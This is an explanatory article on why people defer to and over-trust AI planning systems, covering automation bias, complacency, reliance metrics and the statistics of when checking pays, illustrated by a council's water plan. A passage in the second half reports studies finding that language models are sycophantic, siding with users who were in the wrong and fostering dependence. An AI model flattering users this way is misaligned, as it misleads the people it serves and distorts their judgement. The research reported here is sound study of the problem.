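# Deference to and over-trust in AI planning systems: psychological and social mechanisms

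## What deference, trust and over-trust mean

Deference to an AI planning system means adopting its plan because the system produced it, rather than because anyone has assessed the reasons for it. A planning system is an AI system that turns a goal into a sequence of steps and then recommends or carries out those steps. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking why operators follow faulty machines long before such systems existed, and psychologists, physicians and philosophers have since joined them. They distinguish between several things that everyday speech treats as one. These distinctions matter in practice because a person who overestimates a machine needs different help from a person who has run out of time to check it.

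A city council that needs a ten-year housing and water plan might give a planning system its census figures, land records, budget and well measurements. The system would return several hundred pages covering which districts to rezone and when, where to drill, when to build a reservoir and how much to borrow. If the council has a small planning department and four months before it must vote, it can't check everything, so it has to decide how much to check and which parts.

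### Trust, reliance and deference

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The council trusts the system if it expects the plan to serve the city, knowing that the plan could turn out badly. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case rezoning the district and signing the loan.

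Lee and See connect the two with a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The council could rely on the plan without trusting it if its members doubt the plan but adopt it because a state grant closes on Friday and they have no other plan to submit. They could also trust the reservoir design without relying on it, because the law obliges them to commission one from a licensed engineer.

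Some researchers instead define trust as an intention. In a much-cited 1995 definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions in a simple model, in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and this produces trust as an intention. In that model, the council might have the same attitude towards the system's tree-planting schedule and its reservoir but be ready to act only on the schedule. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because a definition by intention or behaviour confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence, and the Friday vote is a good reason to agree with them.

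A council defers to a planning system when it accepts that a plan is right because the system recommended it. Suppose two city councils adopt the same reservoir plan on a system's recommendation. In one city, the engineers rework the demand forecast and find that the reservoir is the cheapest way to meet it. In the other, the members accept the recommendation unchecked, reasoning that the system uses more data than they could ever review. Both councils rely on the system, but only the second defers to it. A councillor can also defer without relying. She might believe the reservoir is the right choice because the system recommends it, but vote against it because her constituents would lose their farms. Deference can be reasonable, as when a patient defers to a surgeon, but when it is reasonable is a separate question.

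Over-trust is more trust than the system's reliability on the task warrants. Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific, applying to one function of a machine or to the whole machine. This matters for a plan because the system might forecast water demand very well but predict poorly how quickly landowners will sell. A single level of trust in the whole document would then be wrong for at least one of those forecasts.

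Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use over-trust and over-reliance more or less as synonyms, as many researchers do, but one can occur without the other. If a council correctly believes that a system is right in 95 out of 100 recommendations and follows all 100, it over-relies on the five wrong ones even though its trust is perfectly calibrated. Another council that believes the system is infallible over-trusts it, but if the plan it receives happens to have no errors, it does not over-rely, and a review of outcomes would not detect its over-trust.

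### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the standard definition to a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it. For example, a council drills a new well field because the plan recommends it, and nobody checks the water department's own logs, which show that the water table there has been falling for six years. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the council overlooks an old landfill under one of the housing sites because the plan contains no warning about it, and nobody checks the county register, which lists the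 landfill.

The definition requires that contrary evidence be available, as it was in both cases. If the logs had never existed, the same drilling would have been an error but not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. If the mayor hands out the plan the evening before the vote, the members who overlook the landfill are not showing automation bias, and a course on critical thinking will not help them.

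In the remaining cases, Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people never consult the evidence and strong when they know of it but follow the machine anyway. They use "deference" only for strong bias. That seems too narrow for plans, because a council can easily adopt a conclusion on the system's authority without having seen any evidence against it. But the distinction is useful, because the council that never opened the logs has a different problem from one that read them and drilled anyway.

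Researchers disagree about whether automation bias requires over-trust. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that the bias comes mainly from saving effort, and that belief in the superiority of computers plays a smaller part. Others, including Parasuraman and Manzey, who link the bias to attention, treat over-trust as its source. If Skitka's group is right even some of the time, a council with a modest opinion of the system may still leave the well logs unopened because reading them is tedious.

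Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for. The council adopts the plan, which includes a yearly forecast of water use, and after a while nobody compares the forecast with the meters. The council has been complacent even if the forecast proves accurate and no error follows. Romeo and Conti report that researchers are divided over whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena, and they themselves use the terms interchangeably. That may do no harm when discussing a single decision, but it obscures a difference that matters for a ten-year plan, because a council can examine the plan thoroughly before the vote and then fail to monitor it for nine years.

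### How a plan differs from a single answer

Most research on deference, trust and over-trust concerns single answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or which engine is on fire, but the steps of a plan depend on one another. For example, a population forecast determines the number of homes, which determines the size of the pipes, which determines the borrowing, so a councillor who accepts the forecast has already partly accepted the rest.

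The results also arrive late. The council may not learn whether the reservoir was big enough until year eight, when many of the members who voted for it will have left. It also never gets to test the alternatives it turned down. If the city builds the reservoir and has enough water, nobody finds out whether repairing leaks would have done as well for a tenth of the money.

A plan also contains value choices. A system can be more or less reliable in estimating how much water a reservoir yields in a dry year, because that is a factual question. But how severe a drought the city should pay to withstand, and whether upstream farmers or downtown tenants should bear the cost, are questions of value. All of these may appear in the plan as numbers in the same table, so a council that checks only the arithmetic could decide whose land to flood without realizing it.

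### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure, how often a council follows the system's recommendations, does not on its own show how well the council tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a plan contains 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One council accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 90 times out of 100, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 20, by accepting 10 wrong recommendations and rejecting 10 right ones.

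So researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people followed, which is 0 per cent for the first council and 100 per cent for the second. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they rejected, which is 0 per cent for the first council and about 11 per cent for the second.

Agreement has another defect, which Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, set out in a survey of existing measures. If the planning department already wanted the well field before it saw the plan, its agreement with the system is no sign of influence. To detect influence, an experimenter has to record a first judgement, then show the advice, then record the final judgement. For choices between options one can then compute the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person ended up adopting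 the advice. For numbers there is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose the city's water engineer estimates that the city will need 40 million litres a day of new capacity. The system's estimate is 60 million, and she settles on 55 million. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way to the system's estimate. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it in full, and a negative value that she moved away from it. If her first estimate had also been 60 million, the measure would be undefined. Whether 0.75 was wise depends on how much capacity the city turns out to need, which isn't in the formula. If it needs 58 million litres a day, she cut her error from 18 million to 3 million, but if it needs 42 million, she raised her error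 from 2 million to 13 million.

Campagner and colleagues applied measures of this kind to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and systems agreed in up to 81 per cent of cases, but high agreement does not by itself show heavy reliance. The readers of MRI scans relied on the system too little. Their odds of keeping a wrong first judgement against correct advice were about seven times their odds of giving it up for the correct one.

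Such measurements are hard to take on a whole plan. The experimenter needs to know which outputs are wrong, and for a council's plan that won't be known for years. The weight of advice can't be calculated without a first judgement, and a council that asks a system for the entire plan never forms one. Nearly all the numbers on reliance therefore come from short tasks with known answers, and they apply better to the checkable parts of a plan, such as a demand forecast, than to the plan as a whole.

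### From cockpit aids to planning agents

Much of this research began in aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of them did so, even though other instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They contrast this with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Rejection was also a problem in medicine. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that programmers had drawn from specialists. The best known, MYCIN, built at Stanford,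 recommended antibiotics for serious infections and could display the rules behind its advice, but it never entered routine clinical use.

Each of those machines did a fairly narrow job, and its user often had a second source close by, such as an instrument or a laboratory result. A single language model, which learns from very large bodies of text to produce text of its own, answers questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Agents are language models with tools that let them search, run programs and work through many steps towards a goal. Experiments have only partly caught up with these systems, and the usual aid they test still offers a prediction or recommendation for one decision at a time. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments from this field, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all.

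The most widely used measure of what today's agents can do is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80 per cent success. Horizons at 50 per cent are longer, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tests include few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer.

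These are mostly self-contained software tasks that a computer can score, and METR says that agents do worse on messier work. Naam, a commentator who thinks the chart is badly misleading, estimates that the 80 per cent horizon for real tasks inside AI companies is about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, though he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and insiders work faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

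A time horizon measures the labour in a task, not how far ahead a plan reaches. A team of consultants might write a ten-year plan in some months, which is still well beyond the tasks in METR's chart, and no computer can score much of that work. METR has begun to test such work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers and that the staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is closer than fixing a program to what the council is asking for.

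The horizons have been doubling every few months, so these figures will become outdated. But no system yet has a record as a near-omniscient planner, meaning one whose plans nearly always beat what people would have come up with. Any claim about how a council would treat such a planner therefore extrapolates from studies of pilots using checklists and clinicians using diagnostic aids. Those aids were sometimes wrong, and experimenters could show it.

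## How trust in a system forms and outruns its record

When a council receives its first plan from a planning system, its members have not seen any of the system's earlier plans succeed or fail, yet they already trust it to some degree. Lee and See trace such trust to beliefs about the system's performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the system has done and how reliably. A councillor may have heard that its demand forecast for a neighbouring city was accurate. Process covers how the system works and whether its methods suit the job. The water engineer might trust a forecast because she understands how the system calculates it from meter readings. Purpose covers why the developers made the system and whether the council is using it for that. If the members learn that a construction firm paid for the system's development, they may doubt its recommendation to build a reservoir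 even if all its forecasts have been right.

These beliefs correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other, and they tend to develop in a certain order. Lee and See cite Zuboff's field study, in which operators adapting to new technology began with trial and error, then learned how it worked, and finally made a leap of faith. A council using a language model may have to skip the second step, because even the model's developers can explain only part of how it reaches an answer.

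People also infer one belief from another. They take a good forecast as evidence of a sound method, and a sound method as evidence that the developers meant well. Lee and See report that trust is sturdier when it has several bases, which makes sense if the bases are independent. But if the council has inferred all three beliefs from two good forecasts, its trust may feel solid but still has only one basis.

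Trust that forms in this way can be well calibrated overall and still not match the system's real capabilities. If a council trusts every part of a plan equally, its trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. A council that does distinguish between the system's functions may still distinguish too weakly. Suppose the system is right 98 per cent of the time about pipe sizes and 62 per cent of the time about land sales, and the plan contains equally many estimates of each. A council that expects 82 per cent on pipes and 78 per cent on land sales is correct on average, but its trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, as when the developer replaces the model behind the system and the council goes on trusting it as before.

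*Trust in Automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) sorts the influences on trust by source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including the workload, the risk and how confident the person is in her own skill. Learned trust comes from what she picked up about a system beforehand and what she sees while using it. Two councillors with the same plan may therefore trust it very differently if one uses a chatbot every day and the other has spent thirty years designing reservoirs.

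Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found large differences of this kind. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and let them look up anything they liked. Ordinary websites were visited by 82 people for all six questions and by 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit one, but their trust was measured after the task, which may have influenced it. A trusting disposition doesn't always make people careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent.

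### What a clean record justifies

Suppose the system has written 100 plans for other cities and nobody has found a serious error in any of them. Its error rate could still be higher than most people would guess. If each plan independently had a 3% chance of containing a serious error, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 plans had none.

If each plan has the same chance p of containing a serious error, and an error in one plan makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability of 100 plans without an error is (1 − p)^100. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that probability is about 0.003 per cent, so a clean record practically rules the rate out. At an error rate of 1 per cent it is 37 per cent, so a clean record would be no surprise. Statisticians conventionally keep every rate at which the record had at least a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The highest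 of these rates is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it solves the equation

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3 per cent. For any large number n of clean plans the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This assumes that someone would have noticed every error. Plans seldom allow that, since a reservoir that is too small looks fine until there is a drought. Let d be the chance that people notice an error if there is one. The chance that a plan contains an error and someone notices it is then d × p, and a record with no known errors puts a limit only on that product. If people notice one error in five, the equation becomes

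(1 − p/5)^100 = 0.05

so p/5 ≈ 0.0295 and p ≈ 0.148, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, about 15 of the 100 plans would contain a serious error, and the cities would on average notice three of them. About one time in 20 they would notice none, and the record would look clean.

| Plans with no known error | Upper bound if people notice every error | Upper bound if people notice one error in five |
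|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | no limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If people notice only one error in five, ten plans with no noticed errors don't rule out even a system that makes a serious error in every plan. Such a system would have an 11 per cent chance of getting through all ten without anyone noticing an error.

The bound is the worst rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Whether that worst case is acceptable depends on the stakes: a council could accept 15 per cent for a tree-planting schedule but hardly for a dam. The assumptions also favour the system. If the 100 cities share a climate and the same gap in their rainfall data, their plans are closer to one test repeated than to 100 separate tests. A council can count the plans, but it has to guess what share of the errors anyone would have noticed.

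The calculation shows what people should conclude from a record, but psychologists know less about what people actually conclude. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, called research on how people calibrate their trust "rather scarce".

### How trust spreads to untested tasks

The bound holds only for plans like those in the record. If all 100 plans were for resurfacing roads, the record puts no bound on the system's error rate for reservoirs. People may trust it with reservoirs anyway. Lee and See's model suggests that a person who watches a system succeed moves from judging its particular actions to judging the system itself as competent and careful. Because that judgement isn't specific to roads, she applies it to reservoirs too.

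With people, there is some support for inferring competence at one task from competence at another. Lee and See note that we trust engineers we have never met because we trust the education and regulation behind their profession. A language model's abilities can be much less even. For example, METR observed that agents do worse on messy work than on tasks a computer can score. Older machines, such as autopilots, also limited how far trust could spread because they could do only a narrow range of tasks. A general-purpose system accepts familiar and unfamiliar tasks through the same text box and answers both in the same confident prose, so the council cannot tell which tasks the system has done a hundred times and which it is doing for the first time.

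There is little direct evidence. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) noted that earlier work had not compared trust across domains within the same study. In the most relevant experiment on planners, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), only 30 people judged short plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. One planner was a classical solver, which searches through possible sequences of actions, and its plans were always correct. The others used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct.

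After the session with the solver, participants agreed more than at the outset with two of six general statements about trusting AI planners. After the session with the basic language-model planner, they agreed less with three of the statements than they had after the solver. Participants seem to have treated both systems as examples of "AI planners", even though a classical solver and a language model work in entirely different ways and the success of one is almost no evidence about the other. This interpretation is tentative because the study had few participants and no hypothesis set in advance.

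Trust also carries over from one period to another. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 57 participants watched two algorithms decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. One was right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. The experimenters then set both to 65 per cent and stopped telling participants which choices were right. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident. This was understandable, since they had little means of noticing the change. A council is in a similar position if its planning system has been updated since its last good plan.

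### Cues that take the place of a record

When a system's record is short or hard to interpret, people judge the system by what they can see, such as how well its answer reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such judgments are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 participants questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. They also measured each model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer.

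To compare the two, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore helped identify which answers were likely to be wrong, but their fluent explanations conveyed little of that information. In Lee and See's terms, the readers' trust had poor resolution.

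Longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short explanations, and bare statements of the answer with a degree of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the bare statements about nine. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the bare statements least, but they scored 0.54 at telling right from wrong with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Nobody has run this experiment on a plan of several hundred pages, but if the effect continues at that length, a council will trust such a plan partly because it is long.

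The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, which also made it harder for them to act well on their doubts. In 82 per cent of cases on the multiple-choice questions, they chose the answer the model had explained. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Many councillors would have the same difficulty with a hydrological forecast.

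Speed is a more ambiguous cue. In another of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, participants watched either "another person" or a "robot" search for the faint pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. Faster choices looked more confident. The robot's choices also looked more confident than the person's, averaging 54.2 against 45.7, although the experimenters had generated both sets of behaviour in the same way. Participants also rated the robot as more trustworthy. The gap appeared again when the agents compared the populations of countries, but was not statistically reliable when they named the emotions on faces. The effect of the label alone may reflect the authority that people grant machines.

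ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* reports, by contrast, an experiment in which the same chatbot answer seemed more thoughtful and useful after a short pause. The findings are compatible if people interpret speed according to the task. Someone who spots a pattern at once probably found it easy, but an immediate answer to a difficult question may mean that the person didn't think about it. A chatbot's delay, however, may depend only on how busy the servers are, in which case users can't learn anything about the answer from it.

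People also expect machine help to save more time than it does, even though time saved is easy to measure. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 1,237 people doing simple cognitive tasks. The participants predicted that they would finish significantly faster with AI, but completion times with and without it did not differ.

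Warmth and agreement probably affect beliefs about a system's purpose more than beliefs about its performance, because they suggest that the system is on the user's side. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further, and gave the other half the same answers in a neutral style. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version (p = .030).

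Yazan and colleagues treat this as a sign that warmth is especially influential when people are uncertain, but their figures don't establish that. Warmth's estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed significance (p = .057), as did its effect across all answers (p = .077). A simpler interpretation is that warmth raises agreement a little whether or not the chatbot is right. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked.

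Larger experiments have studied sycophancy, the tendency of a system to agree with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with people who gave advice on the same kinds of personal problem. The models endorsed what the user had done 50 per cent more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

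In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot, which the researchers had made sycophantic for some participants but not for others. The sycophantic version raised participants' conviction that they had been in the right by 25 per cent on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10 per cent. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about other people's conflicts, gave results in the same direction.

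A ten-year plan is very different from a quarrel with a friend, but a mayor who tells a planning system that she favours a reservoir, and then receives a plan that includes one, could easily take the plan as independent support for her view. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer sycophantic models and developers use people's ratings to train the next ones.

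Helping to revise a plan may increase trust in a similar way. In one version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants could have the language model rewrite its plan from a step they chose. Because the same model rewrote it, the new plan was no more likely to be correct. Trust afterwards averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 without the option, and participants judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of 2 instead of 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant. The pattern would still be worth testing in a larger study, because councils will usually ask a system to change its first draft.

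### Distrust after a visible error

In other experiments people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, judging from their applications, and offered them a statistical model that made the same forecasts. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

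Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Participants first made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then received the advice.

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. In the first set of experiments, the people who turned away from the model had seen it make mistakes, while Logg's participants generally had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Logg and her co-authors also found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. These findings suggest that councillors will welcome a system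 they haven't seen fail, especially on subjects they know little about, and that the water engineer will resist its advice on water.

Studies with language models show both patterns. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants rated their trust before learning whether the current plan was correct. Trust averaged 3.97 out of 7 for the basic language-model planner and 5.68 for the solver. Participants had evidently responded to the planner's errors, but this differs from the aversion Dietvorst found because they had no human planner to turn to, and a planner that is wrong half the time deserves less trust.

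The participants in Yazan's experiment were sometimes too sceptical. When asked how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot, 31 said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer. For each standard deviation increase in rated difficulty, the odds of agreeing with the chatbot fell by about 85 per cent when it was wrong and by about 79 per cent when it was right. These sceptical participants were hardly better than the more trusting ones at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people also rejected accurate suggestions when a system stated low confidence in its advice.

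The kind of aversion Dietvorst found depends on people seeing the system make an error, and errors in a long plan may not show for years. Participants in the ball-carrying task could trace each step and learned almost at once whether the plan worked. The council can't test its reservoir that way, so its initial trust may go unchallenged until a drought comes. If the reservoir then proves too small, the council might stop using the system altogether, even for demand forecasts, which the system had been getting right.

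## Why people check less as a system proves reliable

A council can pay someone to check an AI system's estimates before it votes, and so find out that a planned reservoir is too small without waiting for a drought. But most checks of a good system find nothing, and as these results accumulate, people order fewer checks and carry them out less attentively. Part of this decline is sensible, because a reliable system needs less checking than an unreliable one.

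### When a check pays

Suppose the plan includes a new well field, and the council could hire a hydrologist to rework the expected yield from the water department's logs. On average, the check is worth more than it costs if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the estimate contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check finds such an error if there is one, L is the loss that the council averts by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. If the hydrologist charges £2,000, finds serious errors half the time and could save the city £1 million in useless drilling, the check pays whenever p is above

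c / (d × L) = £2,000 / (0.5 × £1,000,000) = 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. A reviewer in the planning department who believes that p is 0.2 per cent expects the check to save £1,000 on average. Since that is less than the fee, she stops ordering such checks. But if p is really 1 per cent, each check is worth £5,000, and the city loses £3,000 on average every time she skips one. Her arithmetic is fine. She has only misjudged p, and by less than one percentage point.

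A clean record rarely supports a belief as precise as hers. Suppose the system has estimated the yields of n well fields without a serious error, and that people would have noticed any error. If the reviewer began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, her best estimate of p is now 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 clean estimates that is about 1 per cent, so she should keep ordering checks. She would need 248 clean estimates to reach the threshold of 0.4 per cent, and 498 to reach her own figure of 0.2 per cent. She could reasonably start from a more favourable view, since developers seldom sell a system that is usually wrong, but then part of her confidence comes from that starting view and not from the record.

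Her experience of checking will probably mislead her as well. If p is 1 per cent and a check finds half of all errors, a single check has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding anything. On average, 100 checks save £500,000 and cost £200,000, so they are worth doing. But the chance that all 100 find nothing is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, and the reviewer will then have to justify the £200,000 to the finance committee.

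If she stops checking, she also loses her best way to find out that she was wrong about p. The formula includes only the loss that a check averts on one estimate, but a check on the well field also gives the council evidence about the system's other estimates. A check may therefore be worth ordering even if the formula puts its value slightly below its cost.

Besides any fee, a check often takes time and effort away from other work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits, describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. The council's planning department has only four months, so a reviewer who spends an afternoon on the well logs has less time for the county register that lists the old landfill. A reviewer who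 would bear little of the loss from a mistake also has less reason to check either.

### Why willing reviewers still miss errors

The formula treats d as fixed, but d depends on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer may open the well logs to check and still overlook the falling water table.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

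After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. So the participants could catch the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel and had no new reason to check the routine.

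The comparison groups people whose routine was constantly poor with people whose routine was constantly good. This suggests that people may stop watching a system that performs steadily, even if it isn't excellent. Councillors, like the participants, have other work to do, in their case things such as school closures and a budget. But councillors can put a plan down and return to it, whereas participants had to notice a malfunction while it was happening.

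Attention can also fade when monitoring is a person's only task. Bainbridge cites the vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, in which people watched for rare signals. She concludes from such work that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The good results for single-task monitoring in the flight simulator don't contradict this, because those sessions ended after half an hour.

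Bainbridge argues that people can't keep watch for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it. But it is then unclear who will notice if the alarm stops working. Companies sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A councillor could likewise initial every page of a plan without taking in what it says.

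People also give up searching sooner when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had participants look for tools among other objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. They had learned to stop sooner because there was almost never a tool to find.

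d fell from 0.93 to 0.70 because p had fallen. An improvement in a system can therefore reduce the value of a check by more than the drop in errors alone would. Participants still overlooked fewer tools overall when tools were rare. They missed a tool in 0.3 of every 100 images when one image in 100 contained one, compared with 3.5 of every 100 when half did. The danger comes when people give a system riskier work because it has improved, since L then rises while d is falling.

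The figures from baggage screening don't transfer to a plan, because searching baggage images is quick and repetitive, while checking a hydrological estimate is neither. But a long plan also contains hundreds of similar entries, nearly all of them right, and checking pipe sizes street by street is close to the baggage task.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it can distort the decisions of teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice doesn't remove complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. In their account, the two overlap, and attention is central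 to both.

So a council that appoints an expert reviewer, or asks two members to read the plan instead of one, can't assume it has solved the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that whether people check closely depends on how the person, the situation and the machine interact, so an engineer who reviews a plan carefully in a quiet month might miss the landfill in the week of the budget.

### How much less checking is reasonable

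In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that experimenters had called people complacent without establishing how often they should have checked. Someone with several tasks should check a system less often if it seldom fails. Even someone who checks at ideal intervals will miss a failure that starts and ends between two checks. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency, and an experimenter has to show that people checked less often than an ideal monitor would.

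For the council's water forecast, one can calculate the ideal. Suppose that comparing the forecast with the meters costs c = £2,000, that the forecast goes wrong λ times a year on average, and that a wrong forecast costs the city ℓ = £100,000 a year until someone notices. If the council makes a comparison every T years, it spends c/T a year on comparisons. An error goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so errors cost about λ × ℓ × T/2 a year. The total is lowest when

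T = √(2c / (λ × ℓ))

If the forecast goes wrong once in ten years, λ is 0.1 and T is √0.4, or about 0.63 years, so the council should compare the figures every seven or eight months. If it goes wrong once in 40 years, T is about 1.26 years, or 15 months. The council therefore needs to compare the figures half as often when the forecast is four times as reliable.

Checking should decline as a system improves, as Moray and Inagaki argue, but by this calculation it should decline much more slowly than the error rate. A council that examined the plan before the vote and then didn't check the forecast for nine years would be acting sensibly only if the forecast went wrong about once in 2,000 years.

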